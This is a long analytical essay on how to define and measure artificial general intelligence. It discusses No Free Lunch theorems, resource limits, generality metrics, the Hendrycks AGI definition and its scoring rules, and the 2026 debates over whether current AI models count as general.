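| World | Possible arrangements | Carla finds a prize in | Dan finds a prize in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrangement | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Boxes 1 and 2 always match | 4 | 2 | 3 |
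| Boxes 1 and 3 always match | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Dan's method is cleverer only if the world has the right structure. When boxes 1 and 2 match, he can skip box 2 if he finds box 1 empty.

In a sharper version of the theorem, the result holds for a smaller set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the values of any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set. The set in which boxes 1 and 2 match fails this condition because it includes "empty, empty, prize" but not "empty, prize, empty". Igel and Toussaint calculate how rare closed sets are. With three boxes, 15 of the 255 possible sets are closed, or about 6 percent. With four boxes, 31 of 65,535 are closed, or about 0.05 percent, and the share keeps falling extremely fast as more boxes are added.

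Rare sets could still be the ones that matter, so Igel and Toussaint also consider what real problems are like. In most of them, some points are neighbours, and there is a limit on how much values differ between neighbours. A set of functions with such a limit is not closed under permutation, because shuffling the values could put the highest beside the lowest. The height of a kitchen floor, for example, rarely changes by two metres from one step to the next, so the theorem doesn't apply to a robot that has to walk across kitchens.

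Structure also changes the resources a search needs. If the world has no structure and n of its |X| places hold what the searcher wants, finding one of them takes (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) looks on average. Finding one name in a randomly ordered list of a million therefore takes about 500,000 looks on average, while 20 are enough if the list is alphabetical.

### Why structure alone is not enough

Wolpert (2020) warns in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the fact that real problems aren't all equally likely does not by itself favour any particular algorithm. An algorithm does well only if it suits the problems that actually occur. In the table, both structured worlds break the theorem's condition, but Dan does better in one and Carla does better in the other.

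In one example, Wolpert compares two scientists who have the same set of prediction methods. Both test the methods on data the methods have not seen, but one adopts the most accurate method and the other adopts the least accurate. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well on new data. Wolpert concedes that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer the second approach. Everyone who learns from experience relies on the world having some structure, even though, as David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century, nobody can prove that this structure will continue.

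*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) identifies that structure as simplicity. Almost all possible data is noise. Fewer than one string of bits in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter than itself. Real data usually has much shorter descriptions, and the paper argues that neural networks suit problems of this kind. A preference for simple answers is then enough to learn many different things. Wolpert objects that such arguments merely assume a particular distribution of problems. They do, but a definition of generality for this world can make that assumption. The same few laws of physics govern kitchens, streets and forests, so a learner that exploits what these places have in common can do well in all of them.

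The theorem is separate from the argument about spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks, though Goldfeder and colleagues present that argument as a restatement of it. The theorem limits the number of looks and would hold even if the searcher had unlimited energy to think between them. Both count against competence at every possible problem, but not against competence in four or five domains that share a lot of structure.

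### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued publicly about this issue. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. He said our impression of being general is "simply an illusion". For example, he thinks people play chess badly because they can't explore the tree of possible moves quickly enough or hold enough of it in memory.

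Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. But he wrote that the architecture of a general system is in principle "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory", as well as data. He described human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines, which are mathematical models of a computer that can carry out any computation. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

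Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in February 2026 that they had not confused the two ideas, because they think humans have neither kind of intelligence. They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they don't think is obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

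They are right that people could learn only a small fraction of the possible rules. Suppose a rule answers yes or no depending on the answers to 60 other yes-or-no questions. If the rule has no pattern, writing it down takes 2^60 bits, which is over a thousand times the number of connections in a human brain, so nobody could learn most such rules.

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to almost any computer. A cheap programmable chip with unlimited memory can carry out any computation. So can a person with pencil and paper, who could follow a chess engine's instructions and eventually play as well as it does. But a billion steps that take the engine a fraction of a second would take the person 32 years at one step a second. A system that can carry out any computation also may not be able to find the right one from experience.

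Hassabis's point about inventing chess and aircraft is much stronger, because it shows that people can learn and create things that evolution never prepared them for, within the limits of real brains and lifetimes. Both men can be right, since LeCun was mostly denying that people are competent at every possible problem, while the best evidence for Hassabis concerns people's ability to learn to solve many of the problems that occur. A reader quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* makes this distinction by saying that humans can learn ["anything not everything"].

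Even "anything" goes a little too far, and that discussion, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, leaves room for this objection. Someone could pick a long random string, scramble it with a secure one-way function, publish the result, and ask for the original. A tiny program that had the string in storage would answer at once, but no mind that fits in the universe could work it out from the scrambled version.

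Defenders of general intelligence accept such examples but reply that generality still comes in degrees, and that people have more of it than other animals. A bee builds hives by instinct and a beaver builds dams, while a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. Similarly, nobody can lift every weight, but some people are much stronger than others. This reply defeats the claim that generality is an illusion, but it doesn't settle how much generality a system needs.

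### Wang's definition

According to Bennett, the AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, which makes the resource limit part of the definition. Wang's reasoning system, NARS, works on the assumption that its knowledge and resources are always insufficient. It draws conclusions from incomplete and uncertain evidence and revises them as more evidence arrives.

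Wang's definition describes almost the opposite of AIXI. A program that searches every line of play has no need to adapt, so it doesn't count as intelligent under this definition, however well it plays. A mouse that learns where the cat sleeps after one narrow escape rates highly. But the definition doesn't specify how limited the resources must be or how widely the system must adapt, and a thermostat that learned its owner's habits would also adapt with limited resources.

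Bennett uses this idea to compare systems. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some more, and he counts both the data and the energy a system needs. This comparison can't rank a mouse against a text-only chatbot, because each does things the other can't. A breadth definition can rank them, but only because someone has chosen a list of domains.

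### When thinking can't replace trying

Resources other than computation also matter. Some sceptics argue that a very intelligent machine would be far less useful than people expect, because knowledge of the world comes from experiments, which take time and money. They say simulation can't replace experiments, since a supercomputer can take days to simulate a few nanoseconds of even a rough model of a single gene. Doctors used antibiotics successfully without a complete theory of bacteria because they could try them. On this view, a machine with the same need for experiments would be only a slightly better scientist.

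Critics reply that this argument would also rule out things people already do. Engineers can't add up infinitely many terms either, so they use approximations, and a cook can measure half a cup of water without counting the molecules. People predict small parts of the world whenever they plan. The critics add that civilisation advanced largely by accumulating technique, so better thinking can achieve a lot with the same materials.

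The sceptics are right that thought can't eliminate the need for data, but it can reduce that need, as their critics say. Suppose a robot needs 1,000 one-minute attempts to learn to open an unfamiliar kind of door. A faster processor won't shorten the roughly 17 hours this takes, because the door still takes as long to open. A better learner might need only 100 attempts and finish in under two hours. An examiner who limits computation but not attempts would miss this difference, so R has to include both.

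### A measure that ties difficulty to resources

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) measures generality by how evenly an agent performs across kinds of problem. It calls an agent fully general if it solves every kind of problem up to the same level of difficulty. Difficulty reflects the resources a problem requires, such as the number of items to remember.

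Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that the agent solves. Plotting ψ against h gives a curve that usually falls as problems get harder. Capability is the area under it:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

The next quantity, M, gives successes on harder problems more weight:

M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the problems the agent solves. If the agent solves everything up to some level and nothing beyond it, this average is exactly half its capability. The spread measures how far the agent departs from that pattern, and generality is its reciprocal:

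spread = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1 / spread

Three hypothetical agents solve different sets of problems. The steady agent solves every problem up to difficulty 4 and none beyond. The patchy agent solves half the problems at every difficulty up to 8. The inverted agent fails every problem up to difficulty 4 and solves every harder one up to difficulty 8.

For the steady agent, Ψ is 4 and M is 4²/2 = 8, so its spread is √(16 − 16) = 0 and its generality is infinite. For the patchy agent, Ψ is also 4 (half of 8) and M is 16 (half of 8²/2), so its spread is √(32 − 16) = 4 and its generality is 0.25.

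| Agent | Capability Ψ | M | Spread | Generality | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 | 8 | 0 | Infinite | +1 |
| Patchy | 4 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Inverted | 4 | 24 | 5.7 | 0.18 | −1 |

The last column allows comparisons between tests with different scales. If q is the highest difficulty on the test, an agent that does equally well at every difficulty has a squared spread of Ψ(q − Ψ), and the least general agent possible has twice that. To calculate the value in the column, one subtracts Ψ(q − Ψ) from the agent's squared spread, divides the result by Ψ(q − Ψ), and takes the square root of the absolute value. The value is then given a plus sign if the agent is more general than one that does equally well at every difficulty, and a minus sign if it is less general. The paper's formula omits this treatment of signs, so it would require taking the square root of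 a negative number for the steady agent.

The three agents also use very different amounts of resources. Suppose each extra unit of difficulty doubles the search, so that solving a problem of difficulty h takes 2^h steps. Counting only the problems they solve, the steady agent uses about 22 steps, the patchy agent 184 and the inverted agent 346, all for the same capability. This suggests why limited resources might favour generalists. If all problems are equally likely and equally rewarding, an agent should solve the easy ones of every kind before it attempts hard ones.

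Goldfeder and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from limited resources. They point to ecology, where a generalist species has traits that suit many environments but are never the ideal combination for any of them, and to markets, which eliminate firms that fall below a threshold. Their argument and the opposing one assume different rewards. A mouse needs breadth because it meets many kinds of easy problem and any of them can kill it, whereas a chess engine gets no reward for finding food, so its designers are right to devote all its resources to chess.

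### Results for people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to several tests. They gave 496 people 23 mazes of varying difficulty and found an average normalised generality of 0.31. About 13 percent of the participants scored below zero, meaning they did worse on easy mazes than on hard ones. Capability and generality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03.

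In another test, 48 people and 12 programs completed series of letters. The people averaged 0.45. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns were very capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series but failed easy ones that followed a different kind of rule, and an average score would hide this unevenness.

The researchers also reanalysed an experiment in which people, macaques and six neural networks had to recognise distorted pictures of objects. People were the most capable and the most general. On the easiest pictures, people and macaques always scored above 0.6, but none of the networks did so consistently. These networks are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current vision models. Ten rats that had to remember up to 72 smells showed low generality. Their success depended little on the number of smells, which may therefore have been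 a poor measure of difficulty for a rat.

In a test based on simple environments with rewards, basic learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. Across all the tests, the researchers found little sign that more capable agents are less general.

Measuring generality requires a good scale of difficulty, and the choice of scale can change which system ranks as the most general. When the researchers compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, a type of decision tree was the most general on one scale, but a different kind of program was the most general on another. A generality score should also be reported with the difficulty of the problems the agent can solve, because an agent that solved all the easiest problems and nothing else would have infinite generality.

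The measure's main limitation for a breadth definition is that it does not identify which problems an agent fails. The patchy agent would get the same numbers whether it solved every language problem and no vision problems or a random half of each. An examiner who cares about perception and action should therefore draw a separate curve for each domain, which shows both how far the system gets and where it has gaps.

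### Stating the resources beside the score

In practice, anyone who claims that a system is general should publish four things beside its score in each domain:

- **Time:** how long the system took for each task, and whether the world kept moving meanwhile.
- **Computation and money:** the hardware, the cost per task on a stated date, and how many attempts the system made before it chose an answer.
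- **Data:** how many examples or trials the system had in that domain, including any during the test.
- **Training:** what the developer spent on training beforehand, as far as anyone outside can find out.

A cost limit needs a date because prices fall, and a system that is too expensive this year could pass next year unchanged. Training is the hardest item to compare between systems and people. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so twenty years of growing up takes roughly 3,500 kilowatt-hours, but that leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain. It is more practical to report training separately and set firm limits on the test itself.

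Those limits should depend on the domain, because a late response matters more in movement than in conversation. The working definition therefore replaces R with R(d), a limit for each domain that the examiner fixes before the test. Testing at two or more budgets also helps. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent on the ARC puzzles when it generated six answers per puzzle, and 87.5 percent with 1,024. If the pass mark were 80 percent, o3 would fail at the smaller budget and pass at the larger one.

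In the 2026 comparison of image generators with specialist vision models, the generator that beat the specialists on driving scenes, Qwen-Edit, took 40 seconds per image. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 550 metres in that time, but only about one metre in the time the fastest specialist takes. Qwen-Edit therefore passes a test of judging distance on the road if there is no time limit, but fails if the limit is a tenth of a second.

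## Combining the results and judging current systems

After testing a system in each domain within fixed limits, an examiner still needs a rule for turning the scores into a verdict. Under the working definition, the examiner counts the domains in which the system reaches the required level. Other proposals use the average score. The choice of rule matters little for a system that is about equally good at everything, but it matters more for today's AI models, whose abilities vary widely across domains.

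### The ten abilities of *A Definition of AGI*

The best-known proposal with an explicit scoring rule is *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than thirty colleagues released in October 2025. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which most modern IQ tests follow. Psychologists built the theory from correlations between people's scores on different tests. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as mentally rotating a shape, at the bottom.

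Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 percent is an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
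| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and appointments | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts when asked about history | 4 | 4 |
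| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A third of the 30-point improvement came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, but GPT-5's perception was uneven. It got full marks for transcribing speech and most of the marks for its own voice, but none for telling speech sounds apart, keeping a rhythm or judging music. In vision, it got half the marks for interpreting pictures and none for spatial reasoning or for scanning a complex image such as a maze.

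The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so an examiner can use the best tests available at the time. It therefore goes out of date more slowly than most benchmarks, but different examiners may arrive at different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect people to judge whether an examiner has been reasonable.

The list has a large gap in its coverage of perception and action. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors and actuators. But seeing and hearing also depend on sensors, and they make up a fifth of the score. Apart from producing text, sound and pictures, the main physical skill on the list is moving a pointer such as a virtual mouse, which is worth one point.

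The list is also unfair to some people. A person who can neither see nor hear would score zero for visual and auditory processing, which leaves at most 80 percent, and six of the remaining points, for working memory, also depend on remembering sounds and images. Helen Keller, who had a university degree, would have fallen well short of the standard for a "well-educated adult".

One can reply that the score is for machines, and that psychologists who test blind people leave out the visual parts. If we treat machines the same way and leave out both sight and hearing, GPT-4 gets 27 points out of 80, or 34 percent, and GPT-5 gets 47, or 59 percent. This is fair as a measure of intellect, but it removes perception from the test almost entirely. Burnell and colleagues, who have their own list of ten faculties, think a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, although each extra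 one probably helps.

Newer scores are hard to find. The Center for AI Safety launched a dashboard in late 2025 that tracks the industry's progress by this definition, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. But in August 2026 the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57 percent score that people still quote is for a model from August 2025, so it is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. In Khoja and Hiscott (2025), *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gave a 50 percent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in these figures.

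### What an average can hide

A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in the tenth averages 90 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if the zero is for long-term memory storage, the system has a form of amnesia that severely limits it despite its high score.

The main published alternative comes from Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, who objects that an average lets strength in one ability make up for failure in another. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages, in which a number p controls how far this is possible. For n scores s₁ to sₙ:

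M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

If p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores and takes the nth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is pulled down more by low scores. As p falls further, the result approaches the lowest score.

Three imaginary systems show how much an overall score depends on the rule for combining results. The forgetful system scores 100 in nine abilities and 0 in the tenth. The even system scores 60 in all ten. The split system scores 100 in five and 40 in the other five.

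| Rule | Forgetful | Even | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 60 | 63 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 60 | 57 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Abilities at 50 or above | 9 | 10 | 5 |

The forgetful system wins by the ordinary average, the split system by the geometric mean, and the even system by the other three rules.

Fourati applied the family to GPT-5, starting from the total of 58 percent in the definition's first release. The geometric mean came to 16 percent. It should have been zero, because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, but Fourati replaced every zero with one millionth so that a single zero would not make the whole result zero. The 16 percent depends on that choice, since one thousandth would have given about 31 percent and one billionth about 8.

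To avoid relying on any single p, Fourati averages M(p) over all values from −1 to 1. GPT-4 then scores 7 percent and GPT-5 scores 24 percent. This result is much less sensitive to the floor, since GPT-5 would still score about 22 percent without one. Fourati also considers a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 percent on memory storage instead of 0. Its ordinary average would rise by only three points, to 61, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to 55. A developer who wanted a better score would therefore work on the weakest ability, as Fourati intends.

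Fourati supports the stricter measure in two ways. The first is that GPT-5's score of 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to its ARC-AGI-2 results, which were between 10 and 18 percent. This is weak evidence, because percentages on two unrelated tests have no common unit. Agents built on later models scored above 87 percent on the same puzzles, but that alone would not show that they were 87 percent of the way to AGI.

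The other argument is that human abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in one usually limits the rest. This is a good reason to worry about a system with no lasting memory, but it doesn't justify an overall score of zero for failing in any one area, since people manage without sight or hearing. The geometric mean would give Keller a zero, the same score as an object with no abilities.

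A rule that penalizes zeros also makes the grouping of abilities more important. GPT-5 scored 60 percent for auditory processing as a whole, but Fourati calculates that this score falls to almost zero using the geometric mean of the five parts, three of which were zero. The score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70 percent to 19 or 5 percent, depending on the weights. Anyone could lower a system's score by dividing its abilities more finely until one of them scored zero.

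Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by publishing a profile of their ten faculties without combining the results. They also want the profile to show how uncertain each score is, because an AI system may perform very differently when it repeats a task. A profile loses the least information, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing one as well as the total. But it does not establish whether the system is general, so someone who needs a yes or no must still choose a rule.

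The working definition's count is a reasonable choice for that purpose. Unlike an average, it doesn't let a high score in mathematics make up for a failure in vision. It also need not rule out a system for a single zero, as the geometric mean does. Its weakness is that a small difference in score near the pass mark can decide whether an area counts, so an examiner should publish the profile beside the count.

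### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe published a program of about 960 lines that answered IQ test questions. It recognised common types of question, such as number series, and applied a suitable method to each. It scored around the human average on several published tests but far below it on others. Nobody thought it had average intelligence, because it could only answer such questions.

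Ernest Davis warns that school examinations assume a human test taker, and his warning applies to IQ tests too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that the puzzles in IQ tests correlate, at best, with one kind of cognitive capacity in one species. *A Definition of AGI* adapts tests from the same tradition, so it may have the same problem.

The definition's defenders can fairly reply that it covers far more than puzzles. Sanghi and Dowe's program could not transcribe a talk, caption a photograph or remember yesterday's conversation. Many of the tasks are also worth doing in themselves. If a system accurately transcribes many voices, including in noisy rooms, the examiner can conclude that it can transcribe speech without having to infer some hidden quality. Hendrycks and colleagues add that examiners should reword questions or write new ones, in case a developer has trained the model on the test.

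This reply is weaker for tasks used as a proxy for another ability. Repeating a list of digits is a useful test of a person's working memory, but it is trivial for a machine that keeps the whole conversation as text. A system can also get the same score by using a different ability. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a model uses a strength to cover a weakness, for instance by rereading a very long record of past work because it can't store new memories. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a system that searches the internet for the answers to a history quiz, so that its score reflects its ability to search rather than its memory.

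A machine can also fail a test for a reason that would not apply to people. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people on a visual IQ test, but gained 15 to 40 points, enough to beat most people, when they received the same problems as written descriptions. The visual test, which measures reasoning in people, was measuring how well the models could interpret images.

These examples favour a breadth definition in one respect. If the definition only requires a system to see, hear and move well enough for ordinary purposes, an examiner can test those abilities directly, without a theory of what produces them. The examiner would still need such a theory to predict performance outside the test, such as whether a system that works well in one kitchen will work well in another.

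### Whether abilities fall on one scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a deeper objection to every rule that produces a single number. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are a great many possible goals and environments. Suppose someone sorts these into types, weights the types by importance, and combines the scores with a formula that punishes severe weaknesses. One such model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible one would give a very different value, and nothing in nature would show which was right.

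Like Goldfeder and colleagues, they don't think human abilities are a neutral standard. Humans learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic, have small working memories and read slowly. We can't detect electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, and most environments in the universe would kill us at once.

This also affects how much a single result can show. An image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, which no person would do, but people fall for optical illusions that would not fool a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that neither one absurd mistake nor one excellent score settles whether a system has general intelligence. If they are right, tests like Shane Legg's standard for minimal AGI, which disqualify a system as soon as someone finds a weak point, are too strict unless the examiner ignores weak points that people also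 have in some form.

Some comparisons don't need weights, which partly answers this objection. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten abilities, so its overall score is at least as high under any weighting. But this method works only when one system is at least as good as the other in every ability, so it can't rank a mouse against a chatbot, and neither can Bennett's comparison of adaptability.

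Another reply is that a single scale can be useful even if it is partly artificial. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into one index. Its statistical model assigns each AI model a single ability level and each benchmark a difficulty, using the values that best explain the scores. GPT-5 scores 150.0, GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) 161.7, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 162.5. The uncertainty ranges for the last two overlap almost completely, so the index does not show which is better, but both are clearly ahead of GPT-5. One number can summarise these systems because they tend to improve at many things together. It would be much less informative for a set that included mice and robots. A rise in the index also does not show which ability has improved.

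The objection applies less to a count of domains than to an average, because a count doesn't require deciding how many points of hearing are worth a point of vision. The choice of domains, pass marks and k is still partly arbitrary. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that generality is always relative to the goals and environments someone is interested in, and a published list of domains makes that interest explicit.

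### What the models of late 2026 can do

**Text.** Current systems clearly pass on language at any level up to that of a skilled adult, and in many subjects well beyond it. GPT-5 already had full marks for reading, writing and mathematics, and later models such as GPT-6 Astra have solved almost every problem in some very hard sets.

**Images.** Models describe photographs, read signs and explain diagrams adequately. Their spatial reasoning has been weaker but has improved quickly. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 43.8 percent on a set of spatial problems from the SPACE benchmark, and that GPT-5, released fifteen months later, scored 70.8 percent. The human average was 88.9 percent. The Center for AI Safety ranks models on vision by averaging their scores on five tests, which cover navigation, intuitive physics, mental visualisation, puzzles and reasoning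 about physical action. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led that ranking in late 2025, and several generations of models have been released since.

**Sound.** A system passes at a modest level if it can transcribe speech and answer aloud. Khoja and Hiscott thought the gaps in 2025 were due more to the companies' priorities than to any technical obstacle, since a small startup, Sesame AI, had better voice models than the largest developers. One system must do all the work, so it matters that some assistants process recordings in the same network as text while others pass them to a separate speech recogniser, which loses the speaker's tone and any background noise.

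**Video** was a clear weakness in October 2025. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether events in a short clip were physically possible, according to Khoja and Hiscott. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of a space from different views, GPT-5 scored 59.7 percent, up from GPT-4o's 38.8 but still below the human average. Both results are now more than a year old, so they are useful for choosing what to test in the newest models but not for predicting how those models would do.

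In early 2026 Todd wrote that models often failed at simple web navigation. By September, operating a computer was one of GPT-6 Astra's strengths. The *Remote Labor Index* is a harder test that uses real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio work and web applications. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the result. When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5 percent of the projects. Inbenta's *AI Agents Now Automate 1 in 6 Freelance Jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 now leads with 16.1 percent. Most projects still fail, but they are judged by a professional standard, and a system can fall well short of that standard and still be competent across several modalities.

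Movement remains the hardest domain to credit to a general model. In 2025 Google DeepMind adapted its Gemini 2.0 model to control robot arms. The new model, Gemini Robotics, could fold an origami fox after further training, and it learned some short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. Like RT-2, it shows that training on text and images can help with movement. But Gemini Robotics is a separate model produced by further training, so an examiner testing a public chatbot can't credit the chatbot with its abilities.

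Long-term learning matters in every domain. In 2025, Khoja and Hiscott considered it the only gap that needed a breakthrough. Todd reported in 2026 that models could not learn from more experience than fits in their working context, which he put at about a week of experience. Saving notes helps, but it is not the same as acquiring a lasting skill.

The combined evidence supports passing the best assistants in language, vision and sound, if getting by is enough and any informative response counts as acting. It doesn't support passing them in physical movement.

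### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published a commentary by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen, who argued that machines with general intelligence already exist. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they informally define such a machine as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases. We credit other people with general intelligence from how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. They argue that current language models qualify by the same standard, on stronger evidence than we usually ask of a person.

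They answer the objection that general intelligence needs a body by saying that it "reflects an anthropocentric bias". People would call an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent, and likewise a brain kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and a synthesised voice, and this did not make him less intelligent. They conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence.

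Readers of Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, raised several objections. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking did have a body. He added that people who stress the importance of having a body usually care about receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it, which mollusks do without being remotely human. He also thought the examples showed that the alien was intelligent, not that it was generally intelligent. Daniel Story objected that the commentary defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but then dismisses a requirement based on what humans can do as biased towards humans.

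Conner is right that Hawking's case proves less than it seems to. It has the same limit as Jean-Dominique Bauby's, because Hawking could move freely until he was about twenty. The radio alien is more relevant, because it is another version of the text-only reasoner. But supporters of a breadth definition reject the intuition that such a mind is general, so that intuition can't settle the matter. Story's objection can be answered, because "almost all" cognitive tasks leaves room to omit a few. But the commentary's verdict then depends on whether catching a ball counts as a cognitive task.

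Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. A large enough table that listed a good reply to every possible typed message would pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. He accepts that the table would be larger than the visible universe, but thinks this doesn't affect the principle. How a machine works is therefore relevant evidence, just as shoppers would inspect fruit more closely if they knew that many shops sold convincing fakes. A definition with a resource limit excludes the table, but Maudlin's wider point still applies, and it is the reason to check whether a system is a set of specialists rather than rely on its scores.

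The LessWrong forum post *AGI is Here* reached a similar verdict later that month, after its author had spent about two weeks with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. It uses four criteria that the author would have given in 2018. An AGI should be able to think, plan, achieve goals, and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do. The author considers only the last debatable, because the models can't make a peanut butter sandwich. They attribute this to the software and hardware around the models, and predict that a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics would solve it. The post calls the result "minimum viable AGI", meaning a system just general enough to deserve the name.

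Commenters replied that the author mostly used the models for programming, where they are strongest, and that their competence dropped sharply elsewhere. One suggested that the models had a complete set of skills, but in a different range of domains from people's. The author conceded that the post was not a rigorous argument and was partly an expression of alarm. Todd answers this kind of claim more directly, arguing that some of the gaps are in the models' own skills, and that even if better equipment would close the rest, nobody has AGI until someone has built it. He is right about the sandwich under a breadth definition that judges whole systems as they stand.

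In September 2026, when OpenAI announced "the AGI era", Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, joined those declaring that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus disputed Huang's declaration. Marcus had already co-written *A Definition of AGI*, which requires the level of a well-educated adult in all ten abilities, a much stricter standard than competence at most of what people use AI for.

### How the verdict depends on the choices

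The table below applies different versions of the working definition to a leading assistant of late 2026 that accepts text, images and recordings, answers in text or speech, and can operate a computer. In the table, "the four" means language, vision, sound and movement.

| Domains required | Level in each | What counts as one system | Resource limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | Getting by | The whole product | Usual response times | General, but this is no longer a breadth definition |
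| Three of the four | Getting by | The whole product | Usual response times | General |
| Three of the four | Getting by | One network, with no separate speech recogniser | Usual response times | General only if the network processes sound itself |
| Three of the four | Getting by | Must also learn a secret new domain and retain it without engineers | Usual response times | Probably not general |
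| Three of the four | Getting by | The whole product | Half a second per response in every domain | Probably not general if it reasons before it answers |
| Three of the four | Median adult | The whole product | Usual response times | Uncertain, because of spatial reasoning, video and music |
| Three of the four | Best specialist | The whole product | Usual response times | Not general |
| All four, and moving a pointer counts as movement | Getting by | The whole product | Usual response times | General |
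| All four, and movement must be physical | Getting by | The whole product | Usual response times | Not general |
| All ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI* | Well-educated adult | The whole product | Usual response times | GPT-5 failed with 57 percent; uncertain for newer models |
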